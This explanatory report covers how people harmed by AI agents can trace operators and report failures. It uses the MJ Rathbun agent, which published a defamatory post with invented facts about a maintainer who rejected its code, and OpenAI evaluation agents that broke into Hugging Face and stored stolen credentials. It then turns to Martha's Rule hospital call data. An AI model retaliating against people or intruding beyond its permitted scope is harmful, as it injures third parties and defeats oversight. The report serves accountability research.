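Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design AI systems so that users know they are dealing with AI, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* (2026). The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* explains that the information must be clear and accessible, and that people must get it no later than their first interaction with the system.

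It is less clear whom the duty covers. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that it covers everyone whose rights or interests an agent affects, including the audience for its posts and a person whose account it changes through another company's software. The account holder may never communicate with the agent, so there is no obvious moment to tell them. A claimant who receives a refusal letter is in much the same position, and the EU has postponed the separate duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped to decide their case.

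Providers must also mark AI-generated content in a form that software can read. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) notes that generative systems on sale before August had until 2 December to comply. Such a mark could help an email program warn its user. It wouldn't help the user find the operator, because a mark in the text can at best show which model wrote it, not whose account was used to run the model.

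Some of these duties may not apply to hobbyists. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that a person who uses AI for a personal, non-professional activity doesn't count as a deployer under the Act.

Disclosure was patchy before the rules took effect. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined public documents on 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. For 21 agents, they found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with AI. Six agents presented themselves to websites as ordinary browsers on home or local connections. Companies that sell tools for building agents generally left disclosure to their business customers. Some of these agents may disclose more now, and some may have a disclosure practice that isn't documented.

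Even full compliance would tell people only that they are dealing with AI. It wouldn't tell them whose AI it is.

### The agent that attacked a volunteer

Matplotlib is a free Python library for drawing charts. Volunteers maintain it, and people download it about 130 million times a month. According to Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026), the volunteers began to require a human who understood each change because coding agents had sent them so many poor contributions.

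In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement on GitHub, the site where the volunteers work. One of them, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it under that rule. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice, as Willison (2026) reported at the time. The post was about 1,100 words long and included invented facts. In his series of posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side.

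He noticed the attack because the agent sent it to him. He told the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* that he wasn't sure at first whether he was dealing with an agent or a person. But the account identified itself as an agent running on OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, so a disclosure rule would have added little. He still didn't have the name of anyone who could stop it.

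Shambaugh asked the operator to come forward, anonymously if they liked, and to prove the agent was theirs by sending him a code and then posting the same code from one of the agent's accounts. He also used public GitHub records to show that the agent had worked for 59 hours without a long break and had published its attack eight hours into that stretch. This was good evidence that software was doing the work, but it didn't show who was running it.

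The operator contacted him after six days and stayed anonymous. They described the agent as a social experiment in contributing to scientific software. They had given it its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine and switched it between models from several vendors, so that no vendor saw everything it did. They never explained why they had left it running for six days after the attack.

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without the operator's instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. The speed of the research and the agent's later apology support the first explanation. But nobody could verify the operator, who had a strong reason to play down their part. The vendors' logs might have settled the question, but nobody outside knew which vendors to ask.

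Finding the operator sooner might not have helped. The agent had already told the operator, who says they replied only that it "should act more professional", about the angry reaction. Shambaugh needed to reach someone who could overrule the operator, such as a vendor or the site that hosted the agent's accounts.

He was also unusually well prepared. He knew how these agents worked, had already removed his personal details from data brokers' sites, and had time to publish a rebuttal the same day. Most people in his position would have been slower to realise what they were dealing with.

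### Two investigations of one break-in

Hugging Face had the same problem when OpenAI's agents broke in, despite having its own security team. By the time it announced the break-in on 16 July 2026, it had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events, but its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company didn't know which model powered the agents or whether a vendor hosted that model.

OpenAI's technical report describes how the two companies made the connection. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's staff to strange behaviour in one of their own evaluations, but they did not link it to the break-in. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and told Hugging Face.

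Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its break-in. Its investigators had also found the address of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. It became clear only then, a week after the intrusion had ended, that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.

Each company had half of the evidence and no routine way to compare it with the other's. Hugging Face could remove the agents from its systems without knowing where they came from, but only OpenAI could stop the evaluations that had produced them, and it did so after its own alert.

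### Tracing an agent with a marker

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to make that comparison routine. The vendor's logs already link each call to an account, but the vendor needs something to search for. Their method is to put a distinctive marker in something the agent will read, then search the logs for it.

Suppose GitHub's abuse team had taken up Shambaugh's case. MJ Rathbun's operator had told the agent to check GitHub for mentions, so the team could have posted a comment addressed to the agent containing an unusual reference code. The team would then have noted when the agent read the comment, added a margin on either side for delays and inaccurate clocks, and sent the code and the time window to every participating vendor.

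Each vendor searches the text that its customers' agents sent to the model during that window. If it finds the code, it looks up the account that sent it. It can then warn the account holder, restrict or suspend the account, or pass the result to an investigation or legal proceedings. The vendor runs the search itself, so the team never sees other customers' data. Ordinary operators don't have to register anything in advance.

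Switching vendors wouldn't necessarily have protected MJ Rathbun's operator. The vendor whose model processed the comment would have had the code in its logs, and one match is enough to find an account. The team might not have needed a new comment, because any long, unique passage the agent has read can serve as a marker. Shambaugh's original rejection might have worked if the vendor still had the logs.

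Some agents contact people but can't be contacted themselves. The investigators then have to guess where the agent will go next and leave a marker there, perhaps in a web page or a file. If they guess wrong, they learn nothing, but they don't accuse anyone either.

### How accurate is the search, and what does it cost?

When the operator wasn't trying to hide, Chocron and colleagues' search for exact codes found every code they had put in a conversation, and every code they had planted in a web server's replies that reached the model unchanged. Some agents shorten web pages before the model reads them, which can remove the code. Even when an AI model did the shortening, the visible markers with reported results survived more than 60% of the time.

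A phone agent may mishear a code. For such cases, the researchers use a combination of features that survive transcription, such as the caller's mood, topic and way of speaking. A classifier in the vendor's system reports a match if it finds enough of these features in a session. With five features, it found 96.4% of the marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5% of the others. For web pages, it found 96.9%, but with 10.6% false matches.

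Those error rates are too high for a large vendor. If a million sessions were active in the window, a 1.5% error rate would produce 15,000 false matches. A stricter test, which required at least six of nine features, cut the false-match rate to 0.2% but found only 79% of the marked conversations. It would still produce about 2,000 false matches. If the errors are independent, repeating the test with new features might reduce that to about four, but the chance of finding the right session both times would be only about 62%.

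So a matching code is strong evidence, but somebody has to check a match on features before suspending an account. The tests also used synthetic conversations, stored web pages and a hacking exercise rather than a vendor's live logs. In the web and hacking tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to find.

Searching for codes should be practical. The amount of computation depends on how many sessions were active in the window, not on the size of the whole log, and in tests on up to 13,000 documents, search time grew in proportion to the number of documents. Searching for features takes more computation because the vendor has to run a classifier on every active session. Vendors already run similar classifiers for safety.

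Operators who try to avoid tracing can make a match less likely, but in the tests this tended to make their agents worse at their tasks.

The method can't trace an agent whose operator runs the model on their own machines, because there is no vendor to ask. Shambaugh points out that models that people can run themselves are already widespread and will become more capable. The method also depends on vendors agreeing to search, and a vendor may not want to investigate a paying customer. A law could require vendors to search, but a vendor in another country might ignore it.

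Affected people have to ask an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, to request a search for them. This restriction is sensible because a stalker could otherwise use the system to unmask the operator of any agent he could get to read a message. But it means another organisation has to take the report seriously, and it may not consider one strange email worth a search.

Investigators can already trace an agent by combining platform records, payment trails and court orders. That works for a serious crime, but it takes too long for most of the harm everyday agents cause.

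### Identifiers and contact points

Agents could instead carry an identifier from the start, as cars carry number plates. Chan and colleagues suggest that an identifier could link harm on several websites to one agent, or link an agent to the sub-agents it creates. An IP address would work less well, because it can change and several people may share it.

Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, seven published stable technical details by which a website could recognise them. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so that a website could check that they were genuine. A valid signature identifies the product but not the person using it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) makes a similar point with an imaginary break-in by an agent that calls itself a version of Claude. The name wouldn't show whether Anthropic had told it to break in.

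The main objection to identifiers is that they make people easier to track. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed technical standard, warns that different services could use identity information to follow an agent's activity. If an agent books one household's medical appointments, its activity soon reveals whose agent it is, even if its identifier contains no name. Chan and colleagues add that attackers could use identifiers to find valuable targets, and that the loss of anonymity could discourage whistleblowers.

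A trusted party can hold the operator's name and reveal it only when necessary. China has built a national system that does this and planned to launch it in the third quarter of 2026. According to *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026), one government agency knows which pseudonym an agent belongs to, and another knows the person behind the pseudonym. Websites and the people the agent deals with know neither. To identify the operator, a legal authority has to compel both agencies separately.

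This protects operators from companies but not from the state, as He and colleagues acknowledge. Both agencies belong to the same government, no technical barrier stops an improper request, and the system doesn't tell operators when someone has identified them. A person harmed by an agent can find out who is responsible only by starting a legal process. Even then, the name may not be the operator's, since an operator can pay someone else to register the agent. Registration is voluntary under current law, so an agent like MJ Rathbun could stay outside the system.

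In the Chinese system, the registry can cut off all of an operator's agents without learning who the operator is. Affected people might value this more than learning the operator's name. At present the registry may do so only at the formal request of certain government agencies, and it is unclear how an operator could appeal.

A published contact point is simpler. An agent's profile, and every message it sends, could include an address for reporting problems. The recipient wouldn't have to trace anyone or learn the operator's name. This may be enough when the operator is careless and would be horrified to learn what their agent was doing.

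Messages sent to the address must reach a person, though. MJ Rathbun's operator told the agent to answer comments itself, and an agent that handles complaints about its own behavior may well respond by publishing another blog post.

Publishing an address also exposes the operator to abuse, and the operator may be a hobbyist working from home. Shambaugh found clues to his attacker's location and kept them to himself because he didn't want to start a witch hunt. The person reporting takes a risk too, because she may be giving her email address to someone whose agent is already harassing her. The platform or vendor could solve both problems by forwarding messages without revealing either side's details. It would also need the power to suspend the agent if the operator didn't reply, because an operator who ignored six days of public anger would probably ignore an email.

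## Do people use the channels they are given?

English hospitals received 13,481 calls under Martha's Rule between September 2024 and March 2026, 72% of them from relatives and carers. Calls are rare compared with hospital admissions, which number about 1.5 million a month in England. In March 2026, NHS England counted 1,180 calls at 221 hospital sites, or about five per site and one for every 1,270 admissions. Excluding calls from staff, there was one for every 1,465 admissions.

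The true rate is somewhat higher, because the admissions include patients on wards that hadn't yet started the scheme. It also seems to be rising. According to Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026), hospitals took 1,678 calls in July 2026, the most in any month so far, which is seven or eight per site. (The comparison with March is rough, since NHS England's *Martha’s Rule 2026/27* (2026) advises against comparing its data releases with earlier ones.)

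### Little need or little awareness

If few people call the phone line, ward staff may be dealing with nearly every worry themselves. It may also be that many people need to call but don't know they can.

The call figures alone can't show whether people use the line when they need it, because nobody knows how many had a reason to ring. If ward staff fail to respond to a serious worry in one admission per 1,000, 1,500 patients a month need the line, and the 1,024 calls from patients and families in March could have accounted for up to two-thirds of them. If the rate is one in 100, those calls accounted for at most 7%.

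Calls to the scheme's pilot sites rose from 248 in September 2024 to 728 in July 2025, which suggests that need wasn't the main limit on use at first. Patients can't have become three times as likely to need help in ten months. The hospitals probably extended the scheme to more wards, and more people probably heard about it.

In a September 2025 survey of 2,047 people, only 32% had heard of Martha's Rule, according to NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026). Of those, 83% had heard of it through the news, so about 5% of all respondents knew of it only from another source, such as a hospital. People with higher education were four times as likely to know about it, and awareness was 40% higher in upper income groups.

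Healthwatch Swindon, a local patients' organisation, surveyed 115 people between April and June 2026. *Martha's Rule: getting the right help with it matters most* reports that 43% had heard of the scheme and that many confused it with PALS, the hospital service that handles queries and complaints. Once they understood the scheme, 65% said they would feel comfortable using it. The sample is small, and people who answer a survey about patient safety may be more interested in the subject than most.

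Much of the news coverage resulted from the campaign by Martha's parents. An insurer's urgent line will have no such campaign, so claimants will know about it only if the insurer tells them.

To find out whether few people call because few need to or because few know they can, researchers have to talk to people who didn't call. A national evaluation at 16 NHS trusts may do some of this. It will interview patients and relatives from participating wards, as well as people who have used the scheme, and will survey the public again, according to the Health Research Authority's *Summative evaluation of Martha's Rule*.

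An insurer can measure uptake more easily than a hospital can, by rechecking a random sample of refusals. If the recheck finds 40 wrongly refused claimants and two of them rang, uptake is about 5%. A hospital has no comparable way to check later whether a patient's family was worried on a particular night.

### What stops people from speaking up

Déom and colleagues reviewed 35 studies of hospital schemes and counted how many reported each obstacle. Sixteen reported that few patients and relatives knew about the scheme, and 15 reported that people didn't understand it well. Some people weren't sure how bad things had to be before they could call, or whom to call. Of the 31 studies that covered patients' and families' views, 16 described anxiety, powerlessness or frustration about speaking up.

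These are counts of studies, not patients. A barrier that appears in 16 studies may have stopped most of the people in them or only a few. Several of the studies also took place before a hospital had introduced any scheme, so their participants were imagining what they would do.

In ten studies, staff had trouble explaining the scheme because the patient was too ill to take it in. Six studies reported a lack of time. Some hospitals relied entirely on posters and leaflets, and patients in several studies found the leaflets too wordy or overwhelming, particularly on admission. Two studies reported that patients understood the scheme better when somebody explained it face to face.

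People who did understand it had other reasons not to call. Some worried about seeming rude, burdening busy staff, or facing reprisals. Others didn't think calling was their job, or trusted the team to notice. In four studies, patients preferred staff to raise the alarm for them.

People who trust a team can reasonably stay quiet if the team deserves that trust. Claimants may trust a large insurer's letter in the same way.

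More troublingly, three studies describe staff choosing whom to tell about the scheme. They withheld information from people who seemed too stressed, patients who looked well, or families they thought likely to misuse it. Some staff described certain families as "problematic or demanding". Relatives who have already annoyed staff by raising a concern may therefore be less likely to be told that there is another number to ring.

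### The flood of calls that didn't come

Déom and colleagues found that patients and families made few direct calls, and that these calls were a small part of the response teams' work. Before the schemes started, many staff had expected a surge of calls that would take the teams away from other patients.

Call volumes in England have also been low so far. Five calls a month across a whole hospital site is about one every six days. When seven trusts piloted Martha's Rule in their accident and emergency departments, they received 69 calls between September 2025 and March 2026, or about ten per trust. Healthcare Today reports that the pilot needed no extra clinical staff.

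But a line will get few calls if few people know about it. Staff who fear being overwhelmed by calls, and so tell fewer families about the scheme, also keep the number down. As a rough estimate, if the third of the public who know about Martha's Rule make all the calls from patients and families, and the other two-thirds would call as often, full awareness would raise the March total to about 15 per site, or one every two days. Hospitals might need more staff to handle that many calls, but they would hardly be overwhelmed.

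An insurer's line could be busier, because complaining about a letter is easier than challenging a doctor, and claimants may soon have AI assistants that contest every refusal automatically. But the number of refusals limits the work. If all 360 people whom the claims agent refuses in a week contested the decision, and each case took half an hour, the insurer would need about five full-time reviewers. A company that handles 3,000 claims a week can afford that, but a volunteer project or a small business whose agent emails thousands of strangers would find it much harder.

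### Who gets left out

Several studies in the review reported a concern that educated and confident families would use the schemes most. Nine studies found that low health literacy was a barrier, and ten found that language barriers kept information from families who didn't speak English. In one study, staff were less likely to tell these families about the scheme. The research probably understates the problem, because three of the studies left out people who didn't speak English.

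In NHS England's data, by contrast, patients from the most deprived fifth of neighbourhoods accounted for 25.8% of calls about acute deterioration (a rapid worsening of the patient's health), but only 21.3% of hospital care. For patients from the least deprived fifth, the figures were 14.5% and 18.2%.

Patients from deprived areas account for more than their share of calls. This may be because the scheme reaches the people who need it most, but there are at least three other explanations. The hospitals that volunteered for the pilot may serve poorer areas than average. Patients from deprived areas may deteriorate more often, in which case they could still be calling too little. And staff made about a quarter of the deterioration calls, which depend much less on whether the patient knows about the scheme.

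Differences by ethnicity were smaller. White patients accounted for 85.0% of the deterioration calls and 83.7% of hospital care, and Black patients for 3.2% and 3.8%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. About 4% of the calls concerned patients whose recorded language wasn't English, but NHS England has no comparable figure for all inpatients.

Children depend on adults to report for them. Between November 2024 and March 2026, hospitals recorded 323 deterioration calls about patients aged 18 or under. Relatives made 280, staff made 43, and patients made none. The evaluation of Martha's Rule lists young people without a guardian among the groups who may struggle to use it, along with isolated people, older adults and people with cognitive impairments.

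An AI agent that decides claims for disability benefits deals with many people who find a phone call difficult or a long letter hard to read. Insurers and benefits offices should therefore let a relative, a charity or an adviser report a failure on someone's behalf, by phone, in writing or in person. They often already have the person's preferred language on file, and software can translate a notice cheaply, so they have little excuse for sending it only in English.

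### Asking people instead of waiting for them

The daily wellness question in Martha's Rule is meant to let patients report a problem without having to know that a scheme exists, decide whether their symptoms are bad enough, or bypass the staff treating them. It also reaches patients who have no visitors to call for help on their behalf.

Between June 2025 and March 2026, hospitals recorded 2,386 calls about deterioration. Staff had asked the wellness question in 1,854 of these cases (78%), and the answer prompted the call in 448 of those (24%). So nearly one in five deterioration calls started with a question from staff.

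About 80% of these calls led to a change in the patient's care, compared with 71% of calls where staff had asked the question but something else prompted the call. NHS England warns that it didn't collect the data for such comparisons, so the difference may mean little. But it gives no reason to think that asking people leads to many needless calls.

The 78% covers only patients about whom somebody made a call, so it doesn't show how many patients staff ask overall. It is also unknown how many patients answered "worse" and nothing happened. The interim evaluation found that hospitals could use the question more consistently, and even among these seriously ill patients, more than one in five had not been asked.

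With an AI agent, the asking is easy to automate. Two days after each refusal, the insurer could text the claimant to ask whether anything in the letter is wrong. Suppose 30% of people reply, compared with the 5% who would ring an urgent line unprompted. With the rarer fault (0.2% of claims), the agent would wrongly refuse three or four people before the first sound flag instead of about 20, plus a few more during the two-day wait. The first sound flag would arrive after about a week instead of 17 working days.

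This assumes that people who were wrongly refused recognise the mistake and are as likely to reply as anyone else. The insurer would also have six times as many messages to read, most of them from people who were correctly refused. It could reduce this work by asking about specific facts and having software compare the answers with the file.

Asking for feedback can annoy people. A bystander who has received an unwanted email from an agent won't welcome a second one asking for feedback, so the first email should include the request.

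### Where to report a flaw in an AI system

People who want to report an AI failure to someone other than the operator face a confusing set of forms. For FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI companies, cybersecurity organisations and incident databases. Many AI researchers they spoke to didn't know about the reporting routes that OpenAI and Anthropic offer, or didn't know which one to use for a particular flaw. Companies often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report. Partly because of this confusion, researchers post many jailbreaks (prompts that make a model ignore its safety rules) on social media.

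If specialists can't find the right form, someone whose claim was refused has little chance of finding it, and she would also struggle to fill it in. The forms have between seven and 53 fields, with between four and about 20 required. AI developers ask for the model, its version, how the reporter accessed it and where she was, but a claimant's refusal letter includes none of this.

Several of the forms wouldn't accept her report anyway. The three that security researchers use to report to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI cover weaknesses in the company's own systems that an attacker could exploit, so a misread hospital invoice doesn't qualify. The AI Incident Database would take the report, but it can't reopen her claim.

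Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. Eight share or coordinate reports with other organisations. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to competitors, even when several models may have the same flaw, so someone who finds such a flaw has to tell each company separately.

FLARE-AI replaces this with one form, which starts with three yes-or-no questions. Has the flaw already caused harm? Could someone with bad intentions use it? Does it involve child sexual abuse material? The first two answers determine which questions come next, so a person reporting an accident doesn't get questions about attackers. A yes to the third stops the normal process and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending such material, even as evidence, may be a crime.

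The form requires only six fields, though reporters can fill in up to 30. It also uses earlier answers to save them work. For example, once a reporter names a product, the form links to the policies that the flaw may violate.

She can then download the finished report and send it herself, in which case FLARE-AI keeps no copy, or she can choose recipients from dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. If she names a model, the software suggests the organisations that deal with it. Each recipient gets the report by email or through a direct connection between computer systems. The report uses a standard format that the recipient's software can read, so nobody has to retype it or work out what the fields mean.

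The flaw report form would save time for a researcher who finds a flaw in five companies' models. Longpre and colleagues designed it with 49 experts from 32 organisations, including academics, AI developers, security specialists and people who run incident databases. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found. They pointed out ambiguous terms and asked for an "unknown" option where the form had none.

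The general public took no part in these consultations. A person who can't tell whether an agent was involved would presumably need the "unknown" option for most of the form. Reports go mainly to developers and coordinating bodies, but the claimant's problem is with the insurer that deployed the agent. Her report could reach the company that built the model without reaching the one that can pay her claim. Longpre and colleagues leave to future research whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

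### When the button is right in front of people

Making a channel easy to find helps, but many people still don't use it. Only about one in nine of the doctors who used the AI scribe ever left a comment, although they could do so after every appointment. Even among people who took the trouble to install Mozilla's extension for reporting YouTube videos, only about 4% sent a report that Mozilla counted.

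Some of them had nothing to report, so these figures, like the hospital ones, don't measure how many people with a real problem use the channels. Still, they make it unwise to plan on more than a small minority reporting unprompted, and the 5% assumed for the claims agent looks realistic.

At that level of use, the phone line is far better at alerting the insurer to failures than at remedying them. An insurer that pays only the people who call keeps the money it owes those who don't, who may well be poorer and less confident.

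### Telling people, and making it safe to answer

Hospitals depend on nurses to explain the scheme, and nurses forget, run out of time or decide that a family doesn't need to know. An insurer can avoid this by having its software print the number on every refusal letter, so that staff can't forget to give it or withhold it from claimants who seem difficult. The duty to tell people should fall on the operator, because it's the only party that always knows whom its agent has refused.

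Patients remember little of what they read on admission, and a claimant will remember even less of a notice she got when she bought her policy three years ago. The phone number should therefore appear beside the refusal, with its purpose explained: "If you think we have got this wrong and you need treatment soon, call this number today."

People affected by AI agents should have one number to call. People in Swindon confused Martha's Rule with the complaints service, and AI researchers have trouble working out which of several email addresses to use. Asking callers to choose between two teams, as Croydon does, may work for a hospital, but someone whose claim has been refused shouldn't have to know whether her problem is an urgent case, an incident report or a complaint. The person who answers can work that out by asking her, much as FLARE-AI does with its opening questions.

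An insurer can also test where it puts the phone number, which is hard to do on a ward. It could print the number at the top of a random half of its letters and at the bottom of the rest, then recheck a sample of refusals from each group to find the wrong ones. If 8% of wrongly refused people ring in one group and 4% in the other, it should send everyone the version that drew more calls. The test would need to run for some months because only a few wrongly refused people ring each week.

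Fear is the most difficult obstacle. Patients worry about upsetting the people treating them, insurance claimants may worry that the insurer will examine their past claims more closely, and tenants may worry that the landlord won't renew the lease. Anonymity helps with incident reports, where the aim is to find a fault, but nobody can reopen a claim without knowing whose it is.

For an urgent line, then, the operator has to protect the claimant by how it handles her flag. The reviewer could correct the facts in her file but record the complaint only in a separate system that neither the agent nor the claims staff can read. Otherwise the agent might treat "has contested a previous decision" as a reason to scrutinise her next claim.

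People who call to report a problem also need to hear what came of it, or they may not call again. The evaluation of Martha's Rule recommended that hospitals communicate better with patients about what the hospital had done after a call.

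## Are urgent calls from families justified?

When hospitals planned to let families summon an emergency team, some staff worried about frivolous calls, according to *Is there a role for patients and their relatives in escalating clinical deterioration* (Albutt, O'Hara and colleagues, 2016). Three measures help test that worry. Precision is the share of calls that are right. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that lead to a call. Added value is the share of right calls that reveal something other checks had missed.

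In the claims agent example, the insurer gets three sound calls and 15 unsound ones a week, so precision is 3 out of 18 (17%). The agent wrongly refuses 60 people a week, so sensitivity is 3 out of 60 (5%). If the insurer's own software already caught one of the three mistakes, added value is two out of three.

A channel can do well on accuracy but badly on finding failures that other checks miss, or the reverse. OpenAI's monitor had already flagged every coding session that employees reported, so their reports added nothing to detection, however accurate they were. A phone line with a precision of 17% could still be worth running if nothing else catches the mistakes.

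Hospital call records give a rough estimate of precision, because the team that answers a call records what it found. They also show part of the added value, because English hospitals now record whether the patient's early warning score would have triggered a review anyway. They can't be used to measure sensitivity, because nobody counts the patients who got worse while their relatives said nothing. Measuring it requires studies in which researchers ask every family the same question.

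### What hospitals found when they answered

According to NHS England, 4,336 (32%) of the 13,481 calls made under Martha's Rule up to March 2026 concerned acute deterioration. The proportion was 29% for relatives' calls, 20% for patients' own calls and 60% for calls from staff. Staff have clinical training and can read the charts, so we would expect them to be more accurate. But relatives and patients called so much more often that they still made 73% of the calls about deterioration.

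Of those 4,336 calls, 13% led to a transfer or a specialist referral, 45% to another change in treatment, and 42% to advice only. A call that led only to advice may still have been justified, because the patient may have been getting worse while the ward was already doing everything it should.

NHS England doesn't publish these outcomes separately for families, patients and staff. But staff made only 1,153 of the deterioration calls, so even if all of those changed the patient's care, at least 1,351 (42%) of the 3,183 calls from patients and families did too.

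Most of the other 9,145 calls were also about real problems. Of these calls, 37% were about clinical problems, such as a delayed test or trouble with medication, and another 37% were about communication, including discharge plans. The number of false alarms among the 13,481 calls therefore depends on what the line is for.

| What counts as a justified call | Calls | Share of all calls |
|---|---|---|
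| The patient moved to intensive or high-dependency care | at least 200 | 1.5% |
| Any transfer or specialist referral for deterioration | 574 | 4% |
| Any change in care for deterioration | 2,504 | 19% |
| Acute deterioration, whatever followed | 4,336 | 32% |
| Deterioration or another clinical problem | 7,676 | 57% |
| Any of these, or a communication problem | 11,036 | 82% |

The share of calls that could be called unnecessary ranges from more than 98%, using the first row, to 18%, using the last. The fairest figure for judging callers seems to be 32%, since a mother can notice that her child is getting worse but can't know what a specialist will decide to do about it. The 19% is more relevant to judging whether the line is a good use of an outreach nurse's time.

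Patrick Brady, a doctor who studied family calls at a children's hospital in Cincinnati, also grants in Imperial College London's *Case study 5* that one could ask whether late pain relief is a matter of safety or quality. Either way, he thinks the hospital should have been doing better and that the calls sped up the improvement. Albutt and colleagues, however, doubt that an emergency team is the best or cheapest way to resolve a concern that isn't life-threatening.

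Both can be right if someone other than the emergency team handles the lesser problems. An insurer would have to make a similar choice. A claimant who calls because she can't understand her refusal letter hasn't found a fault in the agent's decision, but if a third of callers can't understand the letter, the insurer should rewrite it.

### Calls that the early warning score would have missed

Staff had recorded an early warning score before 2,255 of the 2,386 deterioration calls between June 2025 and March 2026. For 1,816 of those 2,255 calls (81%), the score would not have triggered a review.

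Of those 1,816 calls, 254 led to transfers or specialist referrals and 994 to other changes in treatment, for a total of 1,248 (69%). The remaining 568 led to advice only.

In the other 439 cases, the score was high enough to trigger a review, and 360 of the calls (82%) changed the patient's care. Calls were more likely to lead to action when the score was high, so the score is a useful guide. But if a call is justified when it changes the patient's care, 1,608 calls were justified, and the score would not have triggered a review for 78% of them.

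This is good evidence that callers notice things the score doesn't measure, but weaker evidence that the hospital would have missed them. Nurses and doctors don't rely on the score alone, and they might have ordered some of the same scans and antibiotics on the next ward round.

The comparison can also understate what a call adds, because staff don't always act on a high score. On Martha Mills's last Sunday, a call from her mother would have counted among those where the score was already high enough, although nobody from intensive care had come to see Martha.

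The scores at the time of the review were similar. Staff recorded one for 2,197 calls, and in 77% of those calls the score still wouldn't have triggered a review. Some callers may have noticed a problem many hours before the score reflected it. Others were probably reporting problems that the score measures poorly, such as pain.

The score comparison also combines calls from staff with calls from patients and families. Staff made 1,330 calls in those ten months. If 60% of these concerned deterioration, as over the whole period, staff made about 800 such calls. Even if all 800 were among the 1,248 calls that changed care despite a low score, patients and families would have made the other 450 or so.

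These figures are management information, and NHS England's caution about such comparisons also applies to them. The hospitals that respond to the calls also record the outcomes, so nobody independent judges whether a change in treatment was necessary. A reviewer who meets a frightened family might order a blood test partly to reassure them, and the test then counts as a change in treatment. Scans, blood tests and similar investigations were the most common specific change, with 444. If a patient's family rings three times, the figures count that patient three times.

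### Do the calls save lives?

In NHS England's *Over 10,000 calls to Martha’s Rule in first 16 months*, patient safety director Aidan Fowler credits the scheme with "over four hundred potentially life-saving interventions". BBC News had already made a stronger claim in a headline about "hundreds of lives saved".

The figures don't support that headline. The "potentially life-saving" category appears to be the one that had reached 574 by March 2026, and 203 of those were referrals to a specialist or moves to a specialist ward. Some patients may well be alive because somebody rang, but others would have reached intensive care a few hours later without harm. Researchers would need a comparison group to tell them apart, such as similar patients whose families had no number to ring.

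Most earlier studies lack one too, though Brady's 2014 study did at least compare calls from families with calls from clinicians. Families at the Cincinnati hospital called the emergency team 83 times in six years, which was 2.9% of the team's calls. Albutt and colleagues report that 24% of family calls led to a transfer to intensive care, compared with 60% of clinicians' calls. Families mostly called about deterioration, as clinicians did, but some also said that staff had been dismissive or hadn't responded.

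Families made these calls when the child's own team hadn't, and 24% of the calls ended in intensive care. That rate looks poor only in comparison with the 60%. Brady concludes that without these calls the hospital would have missed some patients' needs, according to Cincinnati Children's' *Family-Activated Medical Emergency Team Model Demonstrates Wisdom of Loved Ones*.

Two other studies looked at results across a whole hospital. Gerdik and colleagues (2010), in *Successful implementation of a family and patient activated rapid response team*, found that transfers to higher-level care rose after a Florida hospital introduced an emergency team that both staff and families could call. Adverse events outside intensive care fell, but the drop could be due to chance. Ray and colleagues found that the median time between cardiac arrests rose from 34 to 104 days after a similar change. Neither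 study can separate the effect of family calls from that of staff calls. In Florida, patients and families made only 25 calls in two years, which is too few to have changed much across a trauma centre.

Most of the remaining studies describe the calls. In *Condition Help*, Eden, Rack and colleagues (2017) examined why people in Pittsburgh called the line of that name and whether the calls changed patients' care. They noted that such schemes had rarely been evaluated among adults. In *Patient and relative activated critical care outreach*, Odell (2019) reviewed seven years of Call 4 Concern, an English forerunner of Martha's Rule. The review by Déom and colleagues also includes a study of a Texas children's hospital by Bavare and colleagues, and two studies of Ryan's Rule. For these, Dwyer and colleagues asked clinicians and callers about their experiences, and Flynn and colleagues tracked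 what happened after calls about surgical patients in ten hospitals. All five studies examined calls that people made, so they can't show how many patients deteriorated without anyone calling.

Reviewers have found no proof that urgent calls from families save lives. Albutt and colleagues found few studies of clinical effectiveness, and most were fairly low quality. AHRQ PSNet, a patient safety site run by the United States government, summarises another systematic review that found no clear evidence of better patient outcomes.

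The calls could still be saving lives without a visible change in death rates. English hospitals recorded about 50 transfers and referrals after calls in March 2026. If one in five of them saved a life, that would be ten lives among about 1.5 million admissions, too few to distinguish from the ordinary monthly variation in hospital deaths. A better test would have independent doctors, unaware of the calls, read the notes of patients whose families rang and judge what would have happened if nobody had come.

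NHS England says the national evaluation will analyse outcomes, but the NHS isn't waiting for the results to expand the scheme. Healthcare Today reports that all accident and emergency departments will have it by March 2028. Expanding now seems reasonable for a service that costs little and helps many callers with smaller problems, but the evidence that it prevents deaths still comes from individual cases like Martha's.

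### Asking every parent

A hospital in Melbourne found a way to identify worried parents who wouldn't have called anyone. From November 2020 to December 2022, before taking each child's vital signs, staff asked the adult with the child, "Are you worried your child is getting worse?" If the adult said yes, staff asked scripted follow-up questions to confirm that the worry was about the child's condition.

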